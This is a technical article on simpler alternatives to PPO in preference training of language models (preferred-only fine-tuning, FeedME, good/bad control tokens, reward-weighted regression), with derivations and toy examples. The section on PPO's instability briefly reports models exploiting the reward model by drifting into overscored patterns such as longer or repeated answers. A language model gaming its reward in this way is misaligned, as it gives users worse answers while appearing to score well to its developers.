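# Simpler alternatives to PPO before DPO: preferred-only training, good and bad tokens, and best-of-n distillation

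## What problem were the simpler methods meant to solve?

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers adjust a language model so that people like its answers better. A language model writes a response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token given the text so far. In pretraining, its first and longest round of training, the model learns to predict text from the internet. That is a different task from answering a question well, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the pretraining objective misaligned for this reason in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models.

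"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with an algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Human labellers preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But PPO was expensive, and training easily became unstable. Other researchers therefore looked for the same benefit in ordinary supervised training, where a model learns to predict selected text. Some trained only on preferred responses. Some marked text with tokens for "good" and "bad", then prompted the model with the "good" token. Others drew many samples and trained on the best. In May 2023, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) introduced a loss that compares preferred and rejected responses directly, and much of the field adopted it.

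### From comparisons to a reward

The standard recipe has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example responses and developers train the pretrained model to predict them token by token. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. A frozen copy of the SFT model then usually serves as the reference model, and later training should not move the model too far from it.

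Writing a good response takes time and skill, but picking the better of two is quick, so the second stage collects preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first tried asking people for absolute scores, but found that people could not give consistent fine-grained numbers and that comparisons were almost as useful. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

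To turn comparisons into a score, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and one with a much higher reward is almost certain to be. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

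We can work out by hand what any training method does in a toy case. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, G (good) with reward 1 and B (bad) with reward 0, and the reference model gives each probability 1/2. A Bradley-Terry labeller comparing the two prefers G with probability σ(1), or 73.1%, and B with probability 26.9%. Real labels are noisy too. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

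Developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. It is usually the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and training minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss falls as the reward model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one, but contradictory labels limit how wide the gap should be. Over many labelled comparisons of G and B, the loss is lowest when G scores 1 point above B. A wider gap would predict that G wins more often than it does, and would add more loss on the 26.9% of labels that favour B than it removed on the rest.

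### The objective and its known optimum

In the third stage the language model itself changes. The aim is to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how much one distribution differs from another. To compute it, one samples responses from the trained model and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

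*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that without the KL penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. This would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect search, because the objective without the penalty does not reward variety. The penalty also keeps the language model near the kind of text on which an imperfect reward model's scores are meaningful, a purpose Ziegler and colleagues had already identified.

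With the penalty in place the objective has a known optimum:

target(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the response's reward divided by β, then normalizes by Z(x). Ziegler and colleagues wrote this formula in 2019, and Korbak and colleagues interpreted it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the trained model to this target. The formula specifies the distribution that training should reach, but it doesn't produce a trained model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

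For the toy case at β = 1, the weights of G and B are e and 1, so the target gives G a probability of 73.1%. This matches the labeller's 73.1% because β is 1 and the reference model favours neither response. At β = 0.5 the target gives G 88.1%, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.99%. On the objective itself, at β = 1, the untouched reference model scores 0.50 and the target scores 0.62. A model that always answers G gets the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, so it scores 0.31, which is lower than the score of the untouched reference model.

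That result may look perverse, and someone who only wants good answers can choose a smaller β. But the formula gives a standard for judging methods. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that it distinguishes methods that target the wrong distribution from methods that target the right one but fail to reach it. More data and better optimization fix only the second problem. PPO targets the right distribution by construction, though in practice it can stop short. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their PPO runs with an estimate of the optimum, they found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, and longer training closed most of it.

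### One step of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used to train a language model, each step begins with the current model writing responses to a batch of prompts. A reward model then scores each finished response, and the program subtracts a KL penalty from that score. The penalty for each token is β times the log-ratio of the current model's probability for that token to the reference model's.

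A raw score does not tell the optimizer what to do. A reward of 3 is good news on a hard prompt and bad news on an easy one. PPO therefore trains a further network, the value model, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between what happened and what the value model expected is the advantage. The usual way to compute it, generalized advantage estimation, starts from the surprise at each token t:

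δₜ = rewardₜ + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

V is the value model's prediction, and γ is the discount on later reward, usually set to 1 in language-model work. A token's advantage is its own surprise plus all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each token. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that λ trades one kind of error for another. At λ = 0 the estimate relies entirely on the value model, which may be wrong, while at λ = 1 it uses the whole observed return, which is noisy.

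Then comes the update. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability when the batch was drawn. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If a token did better than expected, the optimizer gains by raising its probability, but only until ρ reaches 1.2. If it did worse, the optimizer gains by lowering it until ρ reaches 0.8. Beyond those limits the gradient is zero. If ρ has moved the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the gradient pulls it back. Common practice, according to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to take one to four gradient steps on a batch before drawing a fresh one. The clip is no ornament. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with it and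 −0.39 with no clip or penalty, on a scale where a random controller scores 0.

In the first step of the toy case, the current model equals the reference model, so there is no penalty yet. A well-fitted value model predicts 0.5, which gives G an advantage of +0.5 and B an advantage of −0.5. The clipped update can raise G's probability from 50% to about 60% before clipping removes the incentive to go further. The penalty takes effect in the next batch. At β = 1, G's reward after the penalty is 1 − log(0.6/0.5) = 0.82 and B's is 0 − log(0.4/0.5) = 0.22, so the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.60. It closes when G reaches the target of 73.1%, where both rewards are 0.62 and neither response has an advantage, so training settles there. Along the way, bad samples produce a negative gradient that lowers their probability, a term that plain SFT lacks.

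### Why practitioners found it costly and unstable

The step just described keeps four models in play. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the memory at 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one:

| Model | Job in a PPO step | Do its weights change? | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | writes the responses | yes | 18 |
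| Value model | predicts the reward to come | yes | 18 |
| Reward model | scores finished responses | no | 2 |
| Reference model | supplies the KL penalty | no | 2 |

The total is 40 bytes per parameter, against 18 for SFT. A model with seven billion parameters therefore needs about 280 gigabytes. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) counts differently, including the intermediate results of the computation, and estimates 220 gigabytes for a model of that size. The processors used in that work had 80 gigabytes each. Training only small add-on weights, a technique called LoRA, could reduce the requirement to 68 gigabytes. Time then became the bottleneck, with inference taking 17.23 of the 18.75 seconds spent on each sample. SFT skips inference because it trains on a fixed file of text.

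Instability was more discouraging than cost because more money does not fix it. Zheng and colleagues ran plain PPO on a seven-billion-parameter model. The reward rose and the training loss settled, but human judges and GPT-4 found no improvement in the answers. The model had fallen into fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly, including longer responses. An engineer monitoring only the reward and loss would have missed the problem. Santacroce and colleagues saw a similar failure on questions from StackExchange, where models often learned to repeat their answers during PPO. In that test, their LoRA version of PPO ended with a lower win rate than the SFT model it had started from, 49.4% against 51.7%.

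Small choices in PPO training could have large effects. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) traces instability to swings in the average and range of the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software library for this kind of training, lists eleven tricks for keeping PPO stable, such as freezing the language model at the start while the value model trains. In 2019, a bug at OpenAI flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and overnight the model learned to write only coherent, sexually explicit text.

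Both rivals and supporters of PPO made these complaints. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called RLHF "complex and often unstable" in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced a rival method. But Zheng and colleagues and Santacroce and colleagues, who wanted to keep PPO, described the same problems, and their work suggests that the problems could be fixed. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early summarization results with a single learning rate for all three stages, and their larger models beat the one OpenAI had released. This took more than twenty implementation details, such as switching off dropout, a routine form of training noise that would otherwise corrupt both the KL penalty and the ratio ρ. Reinforcement learning can also be simpler than PPO. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO),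 a later algorithm, drops the value model and instead compares several samples for the same prompt. The case for simpler methods was therefore practical, because although PPO could produce good models, few groups outside the large laboratories had the hardware and patience to make it do so in 2022 and 2023.

### The order of events, 2019 to 2024

Preferred-only training, conditional training (the "good" and "bad" tokens) and the plain version of best-of-n distillation, which trains a model on the best of n samples, all came before DPO. The algorithms built specifically to match the distribution of best-of-n sampling came after DPO.

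- **September 2019.** Ziegler and colleagues combine a reward model, a KL penalty and PPO on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. With 5,000 human comparisons, labellers prefer the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. In the same year other researchers steer text generation with control tokens, the forerunners of conditional training.
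- **March 2022.** Ouyang and colleagues publish the InstructGPT recipe, which becomes the standard pipeline. Around this time OpenAI also offers models trained by a supervised method it calls FeedME: SFT on human demonstrations and on those model samples that labellers gave the top mark.
- **April 2022.** *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a simple form of distillation. A model writes several revisions of an answer in the light of written feedback, a scoring function picks the best, and the model trains on the winners.
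- **May 2022.** Quark, a conditional-training method, sorts a model's own samples by reward and puts a token for the reward level in front of each.
- **February 2023.** Korbak and a larger group of co-authors move quality tokens into pretraining itself.
- **April 2023.** RAFT and RRHF appear. Santacroce and colleagues later describe both as methods inspired by best-of-n sampling that mix preference data into supervised fine-tuning.
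- **May 2023.** The AlpacaFarm benchmark tests a preferred-only method under the name Binary FeedME. A week later Rafailov and colleagues release DPO and use preferred-only training as one of their baselines.
- **June and July 2024.** Three purpose-built algorithms for best-of-n distillation come out within two months: BoNBoN, vBoN and Google DeepMind's BOND.

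## What does training only on preferred outputs teach a model?

Preferred-only fine-tuning is the shortest route from preference pairs to a trained model. A developer takes the pairs that would otherwise train a reward model, deletes the rejected response from each, and runs SFT on what remains. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is

loss = −log model(chosen | x) = −Σₜ log model(token t of chosen | x, earlier tokens)

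It falls as the model gives the chosen response more probability, and it contains no term for the rejected one.

Training only on preferred outputs is simpler than PPO. It keeps one model in memory instead of four, and it skips the slow inference stage because the model generates no text during training. There is no reward model for the language model to exploit, and a team that already has SFT code needs only a new data file. The chosen responses are better on average than the model's usual output, so learning to produce similar text should improve the model. It does, but only up to a limit that can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

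### FeedME and Binary FeedME

OpenAI sold access to models trained in a related way. Its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on the company's paid interface. The main text described reinforcement learning with PPO, but a footnote said that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method", which a later publication would explain.

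Many readers missed the footnote. A writer on the forum LessWrong documented odd, repetitive behaviour in the model text-davinci-002 and blamed RLHF for it in the title of a post. The correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reports that the writer discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them pointed out that the model had not been trained with RLHF.

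OpenAI's model index for researchers, a web page it later took down, listed text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models under a method called FeedME. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) expands the name as "Feedback Made Easy". FeedME was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Only text-davinci-003, released in late November 2022, used PPO. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* made the same distinction at the time, citing the index.

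The disclosure led some people to question whether reinforcement learning mattered much, since text-davinci-002 already worked very well. But this was weak evidence, because much of that model's quality may have come from a better starting model. Text-davinci-001 used the same preference method but started from the original GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 started from code-davinci-002, a newer model that OpenAI had trained on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text.

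Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had only preference pairs in *AlpacaFarm*, so they adapted FeedME to pairs and called the result Binary FeedME. It fine-tunes a model on only the preferred responses, a method other papers call Preferred-FT. In their benchmark, an SFT version of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA wrote two responses to each of 10,000 instructions, and Binary FeedME then continued SFT on the response the annotator preferred.

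OpenAI's labellers judged each FeedME sample against an absolute standard, so they could keep several responses to one prompt or none. Binary FeedME always keeps one response from each pair, even when both are poor. OpenAI also mixed in human demonstrations, which Binary FeedME lacks. Binary FeedME's failure to improve on its SFT starting point in AlpacaFarm is therefore evidence against training on the preferred response from each pair, but it is not a test of FeedME itself.

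### The distribution that training approaches

To find the limit, suppose that both responses in every pair are sampled independently from the reference model. AlpacaFarm's pairs were sampled this way, and InstructGPT's came close, since Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparison data from supervised models and some from PPO models.

Write a(x, y) for the average chance that response y beats a fresh sample from the reference model. There are two ways for y to end up as the chosen response. It can come first in the pair and win, or it can come second and win. Each has probability reference(y | x) × a(x, y), so

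P(chosen = y) = 2 × reference(y | x) × a(x, y)

With unlimited data and perfect optimization, SFT reproduces the distribution of its training text, so this formula is the target distribution of preferred-only fine-tuning. In any comparison, the two responses' chances of winning add up to 1, so *a* averages exactly 1/2 over the reference model's samples. The factor of 2 therefore makes the probabilities sum to 1 without a separate normalizing constant.

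Since a cannot exceed 1, training can at most double the probability of any response. An excellent answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts will appear at most twice in a thousand after training. Bad answers also become rarer only slowly. A response that wins a tenth of its comparisons keeps a fifth of its old probability. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective has no such cap, because the factor exp(r/β) grows without limit as β shrinks.

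In the running example, the reference model gives G and B equal probability. A quarter of all pairs contain G twice, a quarter contain B twice, and half contain one of each. The labeller prefers G in 73.1% of the mixed pairs, so the chosen response is G in 25% + 0.5 × 73.1% = 61.6% of all pairs. Training on the chosen responses therefore moves the model's probability of G to 61.6%. The KL-penalized objective has the same optimum at β ≈ 2.1. A developer using PPO can lower β to raise the probability of G further, but preferred-only fine-tuning has no such setting.

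If the labeller never makes a mistake, the chosen response is always the better of two samples, so the target is exactly the distribution of best-of-2 sampling. In the example, G would reach 75%, because B would be chosen only when both samples are B.

### How much better can the model get?

A theorem in Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, turns this target into a win rate. When both responses come from the original model,

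win rate over the original model = 0.5 + 2 × Var(a)

where the variance is over the original model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The proof is short. The trained model's win rate is the average of a over its own responses. Those responses have probability 2 × reference × a, so the win rate is twice the average of a² under the reference model. The average of a² equals the variance plus the squared mean, and the mean is 1/2, which gives 2 × (Var(a) + 1/4).

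The variance measures how much the model's responses to the same prompt differ in quality. If labellers would find all the responses equally good, or equally bad, the variance is zero and training achieves nothing. Zhang and Ranganath therefore suggest collecting labels on responses that differ more in how much people like them.

The values of a are 0.616 for G and 0.384 for B. Their variance is 0.0133, which gives a win rate of 52.7%. A model that always answered G would win 61.6% of comparisons with the original. No method could do better here, because the original also answers G half the time.

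With noiseless labels and no ties, the value of a for a response is its rank among the model's possible responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. These ranks are uniformly distributed with variance 1/12, so the win rate is 0.5 + 2/12, or 2/3. Zhang and Ranganath note that this matches the figure Gui and colleagues had already derived for best-of-2 in the BoNBoN paper.

Two-thirds is also the highest win rate the trained model can reach against the reference model. Zhang and Ranganath prove only that the win rate stays below 100% when the model can give at least three different responses, but a counting argument tightens the bound. Suppose we draw three responses from the reference model and labellers compare every two of them. Any two can serve as the training pair, with the third as the opponent. If the results are consistent, the best response is in two of the three possible pairs, and the preferred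 response beats the opponent only in those two cases. If the results are circular, with the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first, the preferred response in every pair loses to the opponent. The win rate is therefore two-thirds if the results are always consistent, and lower if noisy labels make some of them circular.

Label noise can greatly reduce the gain from training on preferred outputs. To imitate the inconsistency of human annotators, Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of their simulated training labels, which has the same effect as deciding half the pairs by coin toss. Half of the training examples are then ordinary samples, with a win rate of 50%. Even if the remaining labels were perfect and the judge made no errors, the win rate over the SFT model could not exceed 58.3%.

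The small step has the merit of keeping the target near the reference model without an explicit penalty. No response more than doubles in probability, so the KL divergence between the target and the reference model cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, and with noiseless, tie-free labels it is only 0.19 nats. On the KL-penalized objective at β = 1, preferred-only fine-tuning scores 0.59 in the running example, against 0.50 for the untouched model and 0.62 for the optimum, which is about three-quarters of the possible gain. The method falls far behind only when the developer wants a large change, as at β = 0.1, where it scores 0.61 and the optimum scores 0.93.

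Training longer doesn't help, because the loss is lowest for a model that wins only 52.7% of comparisons. A model that answers G 90% of the time beats the reference model in 59.2% of comparisons. Yet its loss on the chosen responses is 0.95, compared with 0.69 for the reference model, because 38.4% of the chosen responses are B and the better model gives B little probability. An engineer who selected models by loss would therefore discard the better one. Zhang and Ranganath describe two separate problems: a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, and even the lowest possible loss does not produce the highest win rate.

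Zhang and Ranganath also checked the prediction on real text. Using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, they trained a judge model on each of two public preference datasets, then used it to relabel the pairs and score the trained models. On the OpenAssistant dataset, preferred-only fine-tuning had about the win rate the theorem predicted. Reinforcement learning with PPO has a much better target, but it fell well short of its own predicted win rate. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, preferred-only training reaches the wrong distribution, while PPO often fails to reach the right one. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF is best in theory, followed by DPO and then SFT, but that the order is reversed for ease of optimization.

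One can repeat the procedure by drawing new pairs from the improved model and labelling them. With noiseless labels, a second round turns best-of-2 into best-of-4 and raises the win rate over the original model to 80%. But every round needs new samples and labels, and avoiding both was the method's main attraction.

### Stricter filters and graded weights

Choosing the winner of a pair is a weak filter. Zhang and Ranganath extend their theorem to any rule for deciding which samples to keep. Let s(x, y) be the chance that the rule keeps response y. Then for each prompt

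win rate over the original model = 0.5 + Cov(s, a) / mean(s)

The covariance is large when the rule tends to keep responses people prefer. The denominator is the share of samples the rule keeps, so for a given covariance, a stricter rule gives a larger gain. Preferred-only fine-tuning is the case s = a, where the mean is 1/2 and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

With noiseless labels and no ties, the formula gives these values:

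| Examples kept for each prompt | Share of samples kept | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample | 100% | 50% |
| The better of each pair | 50% | 66.7% |
| The best half by rank | 50% | 75% |
| The best tenth by rank | 10% | 95% |

Keeping the better response from each pair discards as much data as keeping the best half of all responses, but the results differ by more than eight points. Pairing discards a good response whenever two good ones are paired, and it keeps a bad one whenever both are bad. Ranking all the responses avoids both mistakes, but it requires a score for each one, from a labeller or a reward model. OpenAI's 7-out-of-7 rule was a filter of this stricter kind, and the two-thirds ceiling does not apply to it.

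Strict filtering has drawbacks. To get 10,000 examples from the best tenth, a developer must sample and score 100,000 responses. Errors in the scores also reduce the covariance, since some responses scored in the best tenth will not belong there. A fixed threshold such as 7 out of 7 keeps many responses to easy prompts and few to hard ones, so the training data shifts towards tasks the model could already do.

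A filter gives each response a weight of one or zero. Reward-weighted regression is the graded version: it keeps every sample and multiplies its loss by a positive weight that increases with its reward. The usual weight is exponential:

loss = −exp(r(x, y) / β) × log model(y | x), averaged over samples from the reference model

The target is then exactly the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, which gives G a probability of 73.1% when β = 1. In theory, supervised training can therefore reach the same target as PPO if each sample has a reward.

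Weighting needs more samples as β falls, because a few responses get nearly all the weight. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then 10,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted ones at β = 1, about 180 at β = 0.5, and about one at β = 1/3. Weighting also can't make use of a good response that the reference model never wrote. PPO draws new samples as the model improves, so good responses that were rare at the start become more common.

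Reward-weighted regression has the same limitation as preferred-only fine-tuning because all its weights are positive. Every response in the data, including the worst, contributes a term that raises its own probability. Bad responses become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one and the terms for better responses are stronger. This indirect effect is unreliable in a real network, and SFT on chosen responses can even raise the probability of rejected ones. PPO, by contrast, lowers the probability of bad samples directly. A developer could subtract the average reward from the weights to make some of them negative, but the result would be a simple form of reinforcement learning.

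### When a stronger model writes the chosen responses

The analysis so far assumes that the model being trained wrote both responses, but often it didn't. Anthropic's widely used dialogue dataset, for instance, contains about 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses from a large language model, and researchers routinely train much smaller models on it. Preferred-only fine-tuning then mainly teaches the small model to imitate the stronger model's output. Neither the doubling limit nor the two-thirds ceiling applies, because the training text is no longer selected from what the small model would have written.

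Zhang and Ranganath cover this case in a more general version of their theorem. Suppose one response in each pair comes from the reference model and the other from a different model, and training keeps the other model's responses only where they win. The result is

win rate = W + Var(a) / W

where W is the other model's own win rate over the reference model and the variance is now over the other model's responses. The starting point is W instead of 0.5, so a strong teacher delivers most of the benefit before anyone labels anything.

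The running example shows how little the labels may add. Let a stronger model answer G 90% of the time, while the reference model still answers G half the time:

| Training data | Share of G after training | Win rate over the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the reference model, chosen response only | 61.6% | 52.7% |
| Mixed pairs, chosen response only | 81.6% | 57.3% |
| All the stronger model's responses, no labels | 90% | 59.2% |
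| The stronger model's responses, only where they win | 93.5% | 60.1% |

Copying the stronger model without any labels beats preferred-only fine-tuning on the mixed pairs. Labellers sometimes prefer the reference model's response, which adds an example from the weaker model to the training data. Using the labels to filter the stronger model's output helps, but by less than one percentage point. A good score for preferred-only fine-tuning may therefore reflect the quality of whoever wrote the responses and be weak evidence of the preferences' value.

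FeedME probably belongs partly in this category. When a commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked which models wrote the samples rated 7 out of 7, Jan Leike of OpenAI answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their habits by imitation, including the repetitiveness that the forum post had first attributed to RLHF.

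## How does training with "good" and "bad" tokens work, and where does it fail?

Preferred-only fine-tuning throws away every rejected response, which is half of the text that labellers compared. Conditional training keeps that text and marks it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score each piece of training text with a human label, a classifier or a reward model.
2. Put a control token in front of it: "good" if the score passes a threshold, "bad" if it doesn't.
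3. Train the model on all the marked text with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. At generation time, add the good token to the prompt and sample what follows.

A control token is a new entry in the model's vocabulary with no meaning of its own. It acquires one because the text after the good token differs, on average, from the text after the bad token. The loss is the SFT loss with one more input:

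loss = −log model(y | x, token assigned to y)

Training on a bad response still raises that response's probability, but mainly when the bad token is present, and nobody uses that token at generation time. The method is therefore meant to let a model learn from bad text without imitating it. An abusive forum post may contain sound grammar and correct facts, which a filter would delete along with the abuse. Marking bad text may also help a model allocate its capacity more efficiently. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a token on junk documents had this effect.

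### From style codes to requested rewards

Early control tokens selected a source or a style. For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, with a code for the source at the start of each sequence. When prompted with "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene if given the code for horror stories and a review of a kitchen tool if given the code for product reviews. An extra code set the review's rating.

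The same trick works with rewards in reinforcement learning. A conventional algorithm learns to predict how much reward an action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the desired reward an input and training the model to output the action. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) did this with the architecture behind GPT, using training sequences that alternate between the reward still to come, the current state and the action taken. To use the model, the user specifies a high total reward, then subtracts the reward received after each step. On a set of simulated robot tasks with fixed training data, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 46.4 for plain imitation of the same data and 63.9 for a leading conventional algorithm.

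These results suggested that conditional training could replace reinforcement learning while keeping the stability of supervised training. Applying it to human preferences only required using a measure of text quality instead of the game score.

### Quality tokens from the start of pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, added the tokens at the earliest possible stage. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, about the amount that scaling laws recommend for that size. There were three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

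| Task | Training text | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic language | 1.95 million documents, mostly from the web | a classifier of toxic comments, applied to each sentence |
| Avoid personal data | 1.95 million documents, mostly from the web | a detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar, applied to each sentence |
| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | 1.5 million Python files | a style checker, applied to each line |

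Korbak and colleagues put a token before every sentence or line, which worked substantially better than one token per document. One likely reason is that, with one token per document, a single insult in a long article would label all its harmless sentences as bad. They left 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly helped general ability. They also blocked the bad token during generation so that the model could not switch into the bad mode halfway through.

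Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that use the scores: conditional training; filtering, which drops low-scoring documents and repeats the rest; unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of tokens in bad text; reward-weighted regression; and a variant of it that subtracts a predicted reward before weighting. They judged the methods on misalignment and general ability. The misalignment score is the average the scorer gives to 4,096 samples from the model, and lower is better. General ability is harder to measure in such small models, so they estimated the KL divergence from a much stronger model, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code.

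Conditional training cut the misalignment score for toxicity by 92%, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. It was also the only one of the five feedback methods on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks, meaning that no other feedback method beat it on one measurement without doing worse on the other. The model kept most of its ability too. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model at guessing the last word of a passage, and after fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, it came closer to the ordinary model than those trained with the other feedback methods.

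Other methods did best on some measures. Filtering produced the cleanest Python style, and it was the only feedback method to match ordinary pretraining on programming problems when each model had 100 attempts. But it also reduced general ability the most on both the code and personal data tasks. Unlikelihood training was the most resistant to hostile prompts on the toxicity task but the least resistant on the personal data task.

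Reward-weighted regression did poorly, although in theory it can reach the optimum of the KL-penalized objective for a given β. The settings suggest that β was too large for the range of the rewards. On toxicity, the reward was minus the probability that a sentence was toxic, so it lay between −1 and 0. With β set to 1, the most toxic sentence in the data still had e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one.

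Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the good and bad tokens had to be there from the start. They took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training text and switched to feedback for the rest. On personal data, conditional training throughout ended at a misalignment score of 0.0013. Using feedback for only the last 1.6 billion tokens of text gave 0.0018, and using it for only the last tenth gave 0.0023. The paper's text says this last run used 3.3 billion tokens, but that is almost certainly a slip, since the full training set has 3.32 billion. The paper's set-up gives 300 million and its figures give 330 million, which matches a tenth of the total. Starting late also left models more vulnerable to hostile prompts. A fine-tuned model reached the same score after one round of increasingly hostile prompts as the model trained with good and bad tokens throughout reached after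 ten.

This is good evidence for using tokens in pretraining, but only indirect evidence on whether to choose tokens or PPO. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the fine-tuning stage, but left it out because their runs were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The same program marked the training text and scored the samples, so the results show how well a model can satisfy a classifier. The tasks also involved avoiding a recognizable fault, which is a different problem from picking the better of two acceptable answers, as Bayes' rule shows.

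### What the good token can reach

Suppose the training responses come from the reference model. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the distribution after the good token is

target(y | x) = reference(y | x) × P(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) gives the same formula for pretraining, with internet text as the prior and the scorer as the evidence.

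Now let the labels come from preference pairs, with the good token on each chosen response and the bad token on each rejected one. The chance that y gets the good token is then a(x, y), its average chance of beating a fresh sample from the reference model. Exactly half of all responses get the good token. The formula becomes

target(y | x) = 2 × reference(y | x) × a(x, y)

which is the target of preferred-only fine-tuning. In the running example, the model gives G a probability of 61.6% after the good token and 38.4% after the bad one. The limits carry over as well, so no response more than doubles in probability and the win rate over the reference model cannot exceed two-thirds. Keeping the rejected responses may help a real network get closer to this target, but it doesn't move the target.

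The rejected responses do leave useful information in the trained model. A response's probability after the good token divided by its probability after the bad one is a / (1 − a), which is 1.6 for G and 0.62 for B. The model has in effect learned which response people prefer, but sampling after the good token doesn't use this ratio.

A binary token worked so well against toxicity because training with it can remove bad text even when it barely raises the probability of good text. The good token can multiply a response's probability by at most 1 / P(good), but a response that never earns the token falls to zero probability. If 98% of sentences pass a toxicity filter, the good token raises their probability by only about 2%, yet it removes everything the filter catches. Even if the filter misses a tenth of toxic sentences, toxic text keeps only about a tenth of its old probability. Pairwise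 labels are much weaker at removal because bad responses often win their comparisons. In the running example, B is the chosen response in 38.4% of pairs.

Training with a binary token therefore works well for removing a rare fault that a scorer can recognize, but poorly for making a rare excellent answer common.

### Finer bins and thinner data

More than two tokens can help with excellence. Suppose a reward model scores many responses to each prompt, sorts them and gives the top fraction q its own token. With no ties or errors, the win rate is again the average rank of the responses the model gives. Ranks in the top bin run evenly from 1 − q to 1, so

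win rate = 1 − q/2

Every response in the bin becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and everything else disappears. The logarithm of the probability ratio is the same for every response the model can now give, so

KL divergence from the original model = log(1/q)

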